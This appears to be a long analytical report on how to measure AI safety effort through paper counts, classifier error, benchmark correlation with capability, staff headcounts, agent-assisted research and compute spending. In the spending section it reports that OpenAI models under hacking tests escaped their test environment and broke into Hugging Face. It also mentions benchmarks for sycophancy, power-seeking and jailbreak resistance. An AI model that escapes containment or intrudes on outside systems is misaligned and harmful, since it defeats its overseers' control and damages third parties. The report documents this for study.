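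*Mapping technical safety research at AI companies*, an earlier count, had a similar problem. It included a paper if the company's website linked to it or its title on a preprint server contained one of a set of keywords. When readers pointed out missing papers, the researchers declined to add them, because adding them for only some companies would have made the comparison inconsistent. This left the count incomplete, but anyone repeating it could follow the same rule.

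### How classifier errors distort a count

A classifier sorted the papers in these large collections, and nobody read them all. When safety papers are rare, even a fairly accurate classifier can give a misleading total. Suppose 300 of 10,000 papers (3%) are about safety, and a classifier finds 80% of them but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would count 434 safety papers, of which 194 are not about safety.

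| | Flagged as safety | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Other papers | 194 | 9,506 | 9,700 |
| Total | 434 | 9,566 | 10,000 |

The reported share is 4.3%, and 45% of the flagged papers are not about safety. This proportion is high because the 2% error rate applies to the 9,700 papers that are not about safety, while the 80% success rate applies to only the 300 that are.

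Write t for the true share, s for the fraction of safety papers that the classifier finds and f for the fraction of other papers that it wrongly flags. The reported share r is then

r = st + f(1 − t),

and rearranging gives

t = (r − f)/(s − f).

With r = 0.0434, s = 0.8 and f = 0.02, the true share is again 0.03. Someone who knows s and f can therefore correct the total without knowing which of the 434 papers were wrongly counted.

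Errors distort trends too. If the true share in the example doubled to 6%, the classifier would flag 668 papers, an apparent rise of only 54%. If the true share stayed at 3% but the false-positive rate f rose from 2% to 3%, it would flag 531 papers, an apparent rise of 22%. That could happen if words like "trustworthy" and "alignment" became more common in papers unrelated to safety.

ETO gives the fullest account of how it tested its classifier. Its staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and labelled each as safety or not. They then built the classifier from 83 simple rules, most based on keywords, publication venues or dates. According to ETO's *Documentation*, 73.1% of the articles the classifier flagged were about safety (its precision), and it found 79.8% of the safety articles (its recall).

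If those figures held for the whole database, the true number of safety articles from 2017 to 2022 would be about 27,500 instead of 30,000, because false alarms slightly outnumber misses. But precision depends on how common safety papers are in the test sample. ETO drew part of its sample from conferences and workshops relevant to safety, so safety papers were probably more common in the sample than in AI research generally. If precision across the database were only 50%, with the same recall, the true number would be about 19,000.

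Disagreement between people over which articles count as safety research also limits how well any classifier can do. Two of the university's researchers independently labelled the same 256 articles and agreed on 75% of them. How good that is depends on how many articles they labelled as safety, because two people who each labelled a fifth of the articles as safety at random would agree on 68%.

The conference count is published with the language model's instructions and its reasoning about each paper, so anyone can look for mistakes, but without figures for precision or recall. The 2019 results give a rough limit on false alarms. The model flagged only 9 of 2,701 papers that year, so even if all 9 were errors, it wrongly flagged only about 0.3% of the papers. At the same rate, it would have made about 40 false alarms in 2026, when it flagged 999 papers. False alarms at a constant rate cannot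 explain much of the growth. They could explain more if recent papers are harder for the model to classify, which someone could test by reading a few hundred papers from each year.

Strauss and colleagues first filtered their collection by keyword, which roughly halved it, and then with a language model, which removed about two-thirds of what was left. In describing their method, they report no comparison with human labels. They also give three different names for the OpenAI model they used for classification, which would make the work harder to repeat.

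### The Safetywashing test

Even if a classifier identified papers about safety perfectly, some of those papers might mainly help developers build more capable models. Blomquist and colleagues asked what metrics could distinguish such papers from those that mainly improve safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed a metric for benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. If models do better on a safety benchmark simply because they are more capable, a rising score is poor evidence of safety work.

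The method has three steps. Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading comprehension, and put all the tests on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the single weighted combination of the tests that best separated the models. The capability score of model i is

Cᵢ = Σⱼ vⱼzᵢⱼ,

where zᵢⱼ is its standardised score on test j and vⱼ is the weight of that test. This one number captured 71% of the variation in the models' results. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by their scores on each safety benchmark, with higher scores always meaning safer, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

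The ability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so a safety benchmark with a correlation that high tracks capability about as closely as another ability test would. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.4 as low.

| What the benchmark rewards | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | QuALITY | 0.89 |
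| Recognising everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding popular misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Avoiding power-seeking in text-based games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.46 |
| Not echoing the user's opinions | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
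| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability. Many scores also rose with the computing power used in training, so a developer could improve them by buying more chips. Other scores fell as capability rose. More capable models were more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear, and they knew more that could help someone build a weapon.

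The choice of scoring method can greatly change how closely a calibration benchmark tracks accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. A popular measure, the Brier score, penalises poor calibration but adds a penalty for uncertainty, which averages p(1 − p) for answers that are right with probability p. A perfectly calibrated model therefore gets a penalty of 0.09 if it is 90% confident in each answer, and 0.24 if it is 60% confident. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between language models' Brier scores and their accuracy, but only 0.20 when they measured calibration error alone.

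One objection is that a property can matter for safety even if it improves with capability. People are better off with a chatbot that doesn't repeat medical myths, even if the improvement comes only from greater capability. Ren and colleagues reply that such problems will shrink anyway as models improve, so safety researchers should focus on the problems that will remain. That is a good reason to be sceptical when a developer offers a better TruthfulQA score as evidence of safety work, but a weaker reason to stop counting research on truthfulness, since improvement may be slow and people could suffer in the meantime.

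Another response is to compare safety techniques on the same model, which holds capability constant. Ren and colleagues agree that this can work but doubt that people will do it consistently. As an example, they cite a bias benchmark that includes some questions only for comparison, because the context makes the right answer clear. Google DeepMind nevertheless reported results on such questions as a measure of safety.

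The correlations might also arise because wealthy developers can afford both more capable models and more safety training. The two scores would then rise together even if only the training improved safety. This probably doesn't explain most of the relationship, because the correlation for TruthfulQA was still 0.70 among base models, which have not yet had most of that training. The correlation among chat models was 0.81, and safety training could account for some of the difference.

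The test doesn't cover interpretability, the largest topic in the conference count, because there were no well-established benchmarks for it. A low correlation also doesn't make a benchmark good, since a test full of random questions would have one too. Ren and colleagues also conclude that alignment theory, which reasons from possible disasters back to research problems, is a counterproductive guide for safety research, but correlations among existing benchmarks can't establish that. A supporter of the theory could reply that the benchmarks don't test what the theory is about, and Ren and colleagues say that current alignment benchmarks do not capture the rare cases that worry theorists.

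Later work has also found that safety benchmarks overlap. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues applied a method from educational testing to eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. The method estimates underlying traits from the pattern of answers to individual questions, as an examiner might separate algebra from geometry in a mathematics exam. They found three main factors, including truthfulness and how strictly a model refuses requests, so the eight benchmark scores should not be treated as eight separate pieces of evidence. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviews the validity of such tests and offers a checklist for designing new ones.

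### Unpublished research and double counting

Counts of published papers leave out unpublished research, and companies do not choose at random what to keep secret. Suppose a developer does 20 safety projects and 80 capability projects in a year. If it publishes them all, safety makes up 20% of its papers. If it keeps 60 of the capability projects secret to protect its lead, the share rises to 50% without any additional safety work. Another reader of Finke's article argued that the real situation is similar, because the leading developers rarely publish research that improves their best language models.

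Strauss and colleagues found signs of a general decline in published generative AI research between 2023 and 2024, steepest at Google DeepMind. They mention reports that DeepMind was holding back papers for competitive reasons. The share of a developer's published papers that are about safety is therefore a poor guide to its priorities unless outsiders also know what it withholds. The number of safety papers is more useful because it at least shows how much safety research the developer has shared.

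Double counting causes the opposite error. The same study may appear as a blog post, a preprint, a workshop paper and a conference paper. ETO merges two records if they match on at least two of four features (title, abstract, list of references and digital identifier), or on one of these plus the year or the authors' surnames. A further rule covers texts that are almost identical. Researchers often rename their papers, so matching on titles alone is unreliable. In the conference count, the full text of 45 safety papers from ICML 2026 could not be retrieved because their titles had changed between submission and publication.

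Papers with authors at several institutions raise a separate problem, because they can be counted more than once. Suppose two university researchers write a paper with one colleague at a company and another at a government institute. Whole counting gives each institution one paper, so this single paper adds three to the combined total. Fractional counting gives the university half a paper and the others a quarter each. In the study by Strauss and colleagues, fractional counting reduced the 1,178 safety papers to the equivalent of 693, since much of the credit belonged to authors at other institutions.

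The method of crediting papers to organizations can change who appears to be doing the work. In the conference count, Google DeepMind has at least one author on 107 safety papers but led only 42. A measure of total safety research should count each paper once. Dividing the credit for each paper equally among its authors is better for comparing organizations, although it gives the person who ran the experiments the same credit as the person who commented on a draft.

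### Citations as a measure of use

Counting papers gives the same weight to a paper that changes how developers train their models and one that nobody reads. The three conferences in the 2026 count provide some quality control by accepting only 20% to 30% of submissions, but acceptance doesn't show that anyone used the result. The number of papers will become an even weaker sign of effort if AI agents make them easier to produce.

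Citations are the usual proxy for how much a paper is used. ETO found that safety articles from 2017 to 2022 had an average of 33 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. For articles from 2018 to 2023, the averages were 28 and 16. These figures suggest that safety research attracts more than its share of attention, but a few famous papers may have raised its average considerably.

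A single database error can greatly change a citation total, as it did in the data of Strauss and colleagues. Under fractional counting, OpenAI's 64 papers on generative AI had 17,709 citations. That total leaves out about 13,000 citations to the company's best-known paper on training models to follow instructions, because the database held only an earlier version with no citations attached. Including them would have raised OpenAI's total by almost three-quarters. Medians, or the number of papers among the most cited tenth, are less vulnerable to such an error.

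Older papers have also had longer to collect citations. ETO adjusts for this by ranking each article against others from the same year. But no adjustment can show why one author cited another. Researchers cite papers to criticise them, to acknowledge where an idea came from or to satisfy a reviewer. A 2015 paper on images altered to fool a classifier had more than 6,000 citations when Toner and Acharya wrote about it in 2022. The count shows how many researchers took up the problem, but not whether any product became harder to fool.

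A developer may also use a published method without writing a paper about it, so the literature may not show that use. ETO's database records citations in patents, which are somewhat closer to industrial practice, though a company can use a method without patenting anything. It would be more direct to ask each developer which of the safety methods published in a given year it now uses.

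## Counting the people who work on safety

Counting staff includes safety work that never appears in a paper, such as research a developer keeps secret and the daily running of safeguards. The usual unit is the full-time equivalent (FTE), the amount of work one person does full-time. Two researchers who each spend half their week on safety count as one FTE.

Outsiders have estimated the number of people who work on safety in two ways. One is to list the organisations that work on safety, estimate the staff of each and add them up. This misses people who do safety work at organisations that aren't on the list. The other is to choose a few companies and search their employees' public profiles for signs of safety work, which misses employees whose profiles don't mention it and everyone who works elsewhere.

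### Adding up organisations

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* uses the first method. In 2022 he estimated that about 300 FTEs worked on technical safety research and 100 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. By September 2025 his estimates had risen to about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs.

McAleese listed 70 technical organisations, including developers' safety teams, university groups, non-profits and government institutes. For each one he looked at the team page, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made what he calls "an intuitive guess" at the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs). The largest entry is the UK's AI Security Institute, with 50 technical FTEs. Anthropic has 40, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5. These four developers have 90 of the 604 technical FTEs at organisations still active in 2025, so on this count about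 85% of technical safety work is done elsewhere.

Individual guesses can be far off. A reader noticed that one non-profit, Apart Research, appeared twice, with 10 and 40 FTEs. The corrected table lists it once, with 30, which lowers the total by 20 FTEs, more than the entry for OpenAI.

The growth figures need even more care, because McAleese assumed that every organisation had always been as large as it was in 2025. His graph therefore gives Anthropic 40 safety staff in 2021, the year it was founded. On the same assumption, the organisations in his table that were active in 2022 had 386 technical FTEs, compared with his original estimate of 300. That gives growth of 56% (from 386 to 604), compared with 100% (from 300 to 600) using the original estimate. The 56% is probably too low because it leaves out any hiring by existing organisations, and the 100% is probably too high because the 2022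 list was shorter and some of the apparent newcomers were already active. A funder can conclude that the field grew substantially but not that it doubled.

A curve fitted to the same data gives growth of 21% a year in technical FTEs. One commenter compared this with an estimate that the number of capabilities researchers was growing by 30% to 40% a year. If safety researchers grew by 21% a year and capabilities researchers by 35%, the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers would halve in a little over six years.

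### Whether the total is too low

Another commenter argued that McAleese was missing between a third and a half of the field, and suggested that the true number might be about 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs. In 2022 McAleese had estimated that there were under 50 technical safety researchers in 2016, but in 2025 he raised that estimate to over 100. If each update finds people who had already been working on safety for years, the latest total must be missing some too.

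McAleese replied that he had added organisations, which supports the argument, and had also changed his assumption about growth. His earlier model started each organisation with one FTE and increased its staff steadily to the current number. Applying that rule to the 2025 table gives only about 33 people in 2016. The new assumption could therefore explain the whole revision, so the revision is poor evidence that people had been missed.

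People who know particular organisations provide better evidence. One commenter believed that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group, put its technical staff at about 18, compared with McAleese's figure of 10. The researcher also pointed out that Chinese groups were missing and that many academics work on safety without using the label. McAleese agreed that he was counting the staff of safety organisations and using that number as a proxy for the field.

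He also overcounted in places. He gave the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre that also studies the ethics of AI, 25 non-technical FTEs. Someone who works there thought that perhaps a quarter of them dealt with the risks of highly advanced AI. They disagree partly about what counts as safety research, and better staff lists would not resolve that. The technical total is probably too low, while the non-technical total could be too high or too low.

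### Searching staff profiles

A Bloomberg columnist asked the main AI developers how many people they employed on safety. When they declined to say, she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to find out. Her column, which Mint carried in March 2026, reports that Glass.ai identified 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, 119 of them at Anthropic. The four companies had an estimated total of more than 11,000 employees, so safety staff made up at most 3.4%.

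Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources to count people who align models with human values, keep them secure or try to prevent them from harming users' mental health. It did not rely on job titles alone, because many AI researchers have uninformative ones such as "member of technical staff". The count also included fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounty schemes, which pay people who report faults.

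Counting this broadly makes the percentage hard to interpret. Bug bounty participants are usually outsiders, so some of the 373 may not be among the 11,000 employees. The 11,000 also include people in sales, law and marketing. If only 4,000 of them worked on building and studying models, for example, the same 373 people would equal 9% of that group.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told the columnist that the figures were too low, but none offered its own. xAI did not respond. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams and that 119 "materially understates the number of people whose day job is reducing risks". This is plausible, because an engineer who removes instructions for making weapons from a model's training data is doing safety work even if she isn't on a safety team.

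But the reply is impossible to check without a number, and FTEs can provide one. Suppose a company has 119 full-time safety staff and 1,000 other employees who each spend a tenth of their time on safety. Counting only the specialists would give 119 people, and counting everyone who contributes would give 1,119. The company has 219 FTEs of safety work. A developer that believes outsiders undercount its embedded staff could ask its teams to estimate these fractions and publish the result.

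The columnist also mentions that one person was the main author of Anthropic's 84-page constitution, the guidelines for how its Claude models should behave. She treats this as a sign that the company invests little in safety. It is at least as good a sign that headcount is only weakly related to results, since one author's work can influence every conversation Claude has.

### Why the two totals cannot be compared

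| | McAleese | Glass.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2025 | March 2026 |
| Coverage | More than 100 organisations | Four developers |
| Work included | Technical safety research, policy, governance and advocacy | Making AI safe and trustworthy, including security and users' mental health |
| Unit | Estimated FTEs | People identified as safety staff |
| Total | About 1,100 | 373 |
| Anthropic | 40 | 119 |

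McAleese's tables list 105 FTEs at the four developers, 85 in technical research and 20 in governance, with no entry for xAI. Glass.ai counted 373, largely because McAleese looked for teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability, while Glass.ai also included people who protect the company's systems or its users. Subtracting 373 from McAleese's total of 1,100 therefore does not give the number of people who work on safety outside the four developers.

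The danger of comparing counts made under different rules is clearest in the figures for Anthropic. A graph of both counts would show the company's safety staff tripling in six months. Some of the increase may be real, because Anthropic was growing quickly, but measuring how much would require repeating the same count under the same rules.

### Staff reassignments and the missing baseline

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents the company's recent decisions as first steps towards rules he wants governments to impose on all developers. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from the teams that train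 and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders.

These are changes in staffing, and a funder also needs to know the starting number. If Anthropic had 40 safety staff, as McAleese estimated a year earlier, adding 100 would increase the number by 250%. If it had 119, Glass.ai's figure, the increase would be 84%. If embedded staff brought the true figure to 500, it would be 20%. Amodei had given no headcount in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he wrote that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks.

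The amount of work added also depends on how long people stay. A hundred people who work on safety for a year provide 100 FTEs for that year, but only about 12 if they return to their old teams after six weeks. The announcement also covers only transfers into safety work, so it doesn't show the net change after resignations, new hires and transfers out.

A transfer has one advantage over hiring as evidence of a change in priorities, because it takes people away from capabilities work. Suppose a developer has 200 safety researchers and 1,000 capabilities researchers, or 20 safety researchers for every 100 capabilities researchers. Hiring 100 more safety researchers would raise that figure to 30. Moving 100 capabilities researchers to safety would raise it to about 33, because only 900 would remain in capabilities.

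How much the public gains also depends on the kind of work. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* describes the new assignments as "safety-related projects", but Anthropic's security programme includes protecting its model weights and algorithmic secrets, which it has commercial reasons to do anyway. If most of the 100 went to security, the increase in work that mainly benefits outsiders would be much smaller than the headline figure. A breakdown by project would show how many did.

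### When AI agents do the research

Headcount is a reasonable proxy for effort if each person does roughly the same amount of work from one year to the next. AI agents, which carry out tasks such as writing code and running experiments with limited supervision, undermine that assumption.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so agents ran for about 25 hours, often several at once, for each day of human work. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked.

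This doesn't mean OpenAI's researchers became four times as productive. An agent that spends all night on a failed experiment adds as much to the total as one that solves the problem. People also had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI warns that the tasks hardest to automate will increasingly limit the pace of research.

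A simple formula shows how much depends on the quality of agents' work. If a team has H people, each with a agent-workdays per human workday, and an agent-workday is worth a fraction q of a human one, the team's effective labour is

L = H(1 + aq).

With a = 3.1, a team of 20 does the work of 26 people if q is 0.1, and of 51 if q is 0.5. The formula leaves out bottlenecks and the time people spend checking agents' work, so it overstates the gain when these are serious.

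Suppose a developer has 20 safety researchers and 80 capabilities researchers, all using agents at OpenAI's average rate. If an agent-workday is worth 0.1 of a human workday in safety and 0.5 in capabilities, safety's share of effective labour is 11%. If the values are reversed, it is 33%. An outside count of staff would show 20% in both cases.

OpenAI hopes that an automated AI researcher could also do safety research, but its 3.1 figure does not separate safety from capabilities. It covers the whole research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Usage also varies widely between individuals. The median researcher used more than $600 of agent services a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. If the heaviest users work mostly on capabilities, then capabilities teams use agents much more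 than safety teams do, and the average does not show this.

The pace of capabilities work matters too. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It attributed much of the acceleration to AI itself. A safety team whose size and productivity had stayed the same would have had about half as much time to study each improvement.

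### Comparing the automation of safety and capabilities

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* for tracking how far AI research has been automated and the effects of that automation. They worry that automation may speed up capabilities research more than safety research, because progress in safety is harder to measure. For example, an AI agent can check whether a change to a model raises its score on a coding test, but it is harder to check whether the change has made the model more honest, since a model that hides its misbehaviour may look the same as one that has stopped misbehaving.

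Three of the metrics could reveal such a gap:

- **Test scores.** Developers would compare how quickly AI systems improve at safety research tasks and at capabilities research tasks. Existing tests mostly cover software engineering, so someone would first have to write more tests for work such as interpretability and red-teaming.
- **Controlled experiments.** Researchers would give the same tasks to people working alone, AI systems working alone, and people working with AI. If AI helped people much more with capabilities tasks than with safety tasks, that would be direct evidence of a gap. But experts' time is expensive, and results are hard to compare across years because the participants differ.
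- **Staff surveys.** Developers would ask researchers how many hours a week AI saves them on each kind of task, then compare the answers of safety teams with those of teams that train models. Surveys are cheap, and Anthropic has already asked its staff whether one of its models could replace a junior researcher.

Chan and colleagues recommend that companies start with tests and surveys. People surveyed may overestimate how much the tools help at first and underestimate it once they are used to them. That matters less for a comparison between teams if both make the same mistake. A more serious problem is that safety researchers could honestly report saving as much time as their colleagues while making less progress, because faster experiments don't help much when nobody can tell whether the results make a model safer. Equal time savings would therefore be weak evidence that safety research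 was keeping up.

Headcount is also among the 14 metrics. Chan and colleagues want companies to report the number and seniority of AI researchers by team, leaving out product, business and legal staff, but they treat a fall in the number as a possible sign of automation. So a developer that cut its safety team from 100 people to 60 might be neglecting safety, or it might have handed routine work to agents. Even then, fewer people would be left to check the agents' work. Headcount could also stay high until automation was nearly complete, because people become more valuable while research still depends on tasks that only they can do.

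Chan and colleagues also propose software that would record how researchers divide their time between activities such as writing code, designing experiments and reviewing agents' output. They intend it to track automation and oversight, but a developer could add a category for safety work and obtain an FTE figure that didn't depend on job titles, which would help with counting embedded staff. Employees might reasonably object to having their screens monitored, and the software would miss thinking done away from a computer.

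Personnel departments already count staff by role, so a developer could publish the size of each safety team with little effort. To make the figures comparable from year to year, it would also have to report how much work AI agents did for each team, which depends on the computing power the team receives.

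## Measuring the money and computing power given to safety

Spending has an advantage over headcount as a measure because it puts salaries, grants and computer chips into one unit. Chips matter most at a company like Anthropic, where computing power is the largest expense. But a dollar total is useful only if someone can decide which spending went to safety, and the usual rules for counting research spending don't settle that.

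### How statisticians count research spending

Most rich countries measure research and development (R&D) using the *Frascati Manual*, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) first drew up in 1963 and last revised in 2015. The manual defines R&D as creative and systematic work that adds to the stock of knowledge or finds new applications for it. A project qualifies if it is new, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and recorded well enough for others to reproduce or use.

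Statisticians then ask the organisations that carry out research what they spent on wages, other running costs, equipment and buildings, and where the money came from. They use only these organisations' figures because adding the funders' figures would count the same money twice. If a foundation gives a university $1 million for research and the university spends it, the correct total is $1 million.

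These rules work well for a laboratory developing a vaccine but less well for AI safety, because much of the work that protects the public isn't R&D, and developers also direct much of their R&D at things other than safety.

| Activity | R&D under the manual? | Safety work? |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing a way to detect deception in models | Yes | Yes |
| Running an established monitoring system every day | No, this is routine operation | Yes |
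| Investigating a security breach | Mostly no | Yes |
| Using new methods to train a more capable model | Yes | Partly, if some of the training teaches safe behaviour |
| Delaying a training run until security improves | No, a delay is not research | Yes |

The third row has a real example. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Experts estimated that the computing power used in OpenAI's investigation cost between $4 million and $15 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). That is a large sum by the standards of academic safety research, but almost none of it would appear in R&D statistics unless the investigation produced new knowledge.

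The manual also sorts government research budgets by purpose, such as health, defence or the environment, but AI safety is not on the list. A developer could follow the rules and report billions of dollars of R&D without revealing how much of it was for safety.

### Costs that safety shares with capability

Even a developer that wanted to publish a safety figure would have to divide costs that serve both safety and commercial purposes. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company now applies its main alignment techniques at more stages of this training. It is improving the reward models that score behaviour so that they discourage unsafe actions, and it is training its models to be more honest about what they have done and what they can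 do. A coding assistant that admits when its program doesn't work is both safer and easier to sell.

Suppose a training run costs $100 million and 15% of its tasks teach safe behaviour. Leaving those tasks out would save only $8 million, because the developer would still pay for the rest of the set-up. An accountant who divides the cost in proportion to the tasks would assign $15 million to safety. One who counts only the extra cost would assign $8 million. A third, who assigns each run's whole cost to its main purpose, would assign nothing to safety, because the run's main purpose was to improve the product.

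All three rules are defensible, so a safety figure means little unless the developer says which rule it used. The choice is also becoming more important. OpenAI says it has moved safety work deeper into model development, which puts more of the cost in the category that the three accountants count differently.

### What Anthropic's prospectus reports

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its prospectus for selling shares to the public. The Indian Express (2026) reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Revenue grew even faster, so these costs fell from 201% of revenue to 55%.

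Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, draws further details from the filing. Paying customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's spending on computing power in the first half of 2026. The other 73% or more covered research, model development, the company's own use of its models, and free users. Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" and assesses it "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", so its accounts would not naturally list safety separately.

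For the share that goes to safety, Gan uses a separate September 2026 publication in which Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its research computing power went to safety during one week. The estimate relied on what Gan calls best-effort labels.

The two documents allow a rough estimate in dollars. If research took between 50% and 73% of the $8.95 billion, and that week was typical, Anthropic used between $270 million and $390 million of computing power for safety research in half a year. Every step is weak. The week may have been unusual, the labels may be wrong, and 73% is probably too high for research because it includes free users. The estimate also leaves out salaries and the daily running of safeguards. But a funder with only the headcounts couldn't tell whether the amount was closer to $3 million or $300 million.

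Outsiders usually have little information about AI companies' spending, as an earlier estimate shows. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, put Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at about $9.7 billion, of which $4.1 billion went on training models. It relied on press reports of the company's finances, and the total came from a projection made in December 2025. Epoch AI divides spending into computing power for R&D, other computing power, staff, and everything else, but for Anthropic it could not separate out even staff costs.

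Some of the cost of safety is lost sales, which don't appear as expenses. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. Closing such accounts is a safeguard that costs the company sales. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, and The Indian Express reports $16.3 billion for the first half. The sales in question were therefore worth roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, several times the estimate for safety research.

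Not all of that should count as a cost of protecting the public, though. *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* (Fried, 2026) reports that some outside experts attribute much of this revenue to distillation, in which someone queries a model an enormous number of times and trains another on the answers. Anthropic has a strong commercial reason to stop distillation.

Delays are another hidden cost. Anthropic put off the initial training of a new model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft. According to the prospectus, demand for Anthropic's computing power has historically exceeded supply, so the company could probably limit the cost of such a delay by putting most of the idle chips to other uses. The larger loss would be the head start it gave to competitors, which doesn't appear in financial accounts.

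Mowshowitz, a blogger who read the filing closely, thinks it plays down the company's willingness to accept real costs for safety. That is a reason not to read too much into a prospectus. Its audience is investors, who may not want to hear about spending that brings no return, so a company that spends heavily on safety might still say little about it.

### Adding up grants

Philanthropic funding looks easier to count, because foundations tend to announce their grants. In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million. That December OpenAI announced another $10 million in grants for alignment research, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who had also contributed to the first fund. In February 2025 the foundation Open Philanthropy said it expected to spend about $40 million on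 technical safety research over the next five months.

Adding these announcements together would not give a total for the field. The sum could include the December grants twice, once under OpenAI and once under Schmidt. Announcements also show what funders plan to spend, and the money may reach researchers years later or not at all. They leave out private donations and universities' own money. The Frascati approach would avoid most of these problems by asking recipients what they spent, but someone would first have to decide which recipients to ask. McAleese faced the same difficulty when he listed safety organisations.

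The amounts still suggest that most of the resources for safety work may be inside the developers, even if most of the people work outside them. By McAleese's count, about 85% of technical safety staff worked outside the four developers in his table. But if the estimate for Anthropic is even roughly right, one developer's computing power for safety research costs far more in half a year than any of these grant programmes set out to spend.

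### OpenAI's pledge of 2023

Computing power is in some ways a better measure than money. A developer's teams compete for its chips, so when the company promises computing power to safety, it commits to giving up capacity it would like to use elsewhere.

OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in July 2023. According to Gan's summary, the company pledged to devote, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It set up a "Superalignment" team to do the work.

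OpenAI never fulfilled the commitment, according to Fortune (2024). The magazine's sources said that the company's leaders turned down the team's requests for computing power and that Bob McGrew, then a vice president of research, told the team. The team published some work, including experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but a source said it had to give up its more ambitious ideas. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, wrote after resigning that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

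The sources were anonymous, and neither McGrew nor Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, responded to Fortune. Leike's public posts make the account more credible, since he had led the team and complained under his own name.

An outsider could not have checked the pledge without knowing how much computing power OpenAI had in July 2023 and how much the team used. The wording is also ambiguous. Suppose OpenAI had 25 units of computing power at the time. The pledge could mean that the team would have 5 units available throughout the four years. It could also mean that the team's total use over the four years would equal what 5 units could do in one year, which averages 1.25 units, a quarter as much.

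### A constant share of a growing stock

The pledge also fixed an amount, because it was for a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had already secured. A fixed amount becomes a smaller share as a company's computing power grows. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI's data-centre capacity roughly tripled each year between 2023 and 2025. At that rate, a fifth of the original stock would be about 2% of the total after two years and 0.25% after four.

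If a company promises a constant share of whatever it has, the amount grows instead. Write K for the stock of computing power at the start, d for the time it takes to double, and s for the share given to safety. The amount for safety after time t is then

sK × 2^(t/d).

In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months, so a developer that keeps giving 5% of it to safety has twice as much computing power for safety after six months and four times as much after a year. Anthropic's spending on computing also quadrupled in a year, from $1.39 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, although spending only roughly indicates the number or power of the chips.

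A developer could cut the share of its resources given to safety and still truthfully announce a record investment in safety. If its computing power doubled from 100 units to 200 while the safety share fell from 5% to 4%, the amount given to safety would rise from 5 units to 8, and the amount given to everything else would rise from 95 to 192.

The amount of money or computing power given to safety shows how many experiments a safety team can run. An experiment on a small model needs the same resources even if the company has also built a large one. The share of the company's total that goes to safety is a better indicator of its priorities and, if each new model needs more computing power to test than the last, of whether safety work is keeping up.

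### The overhead of monitoring

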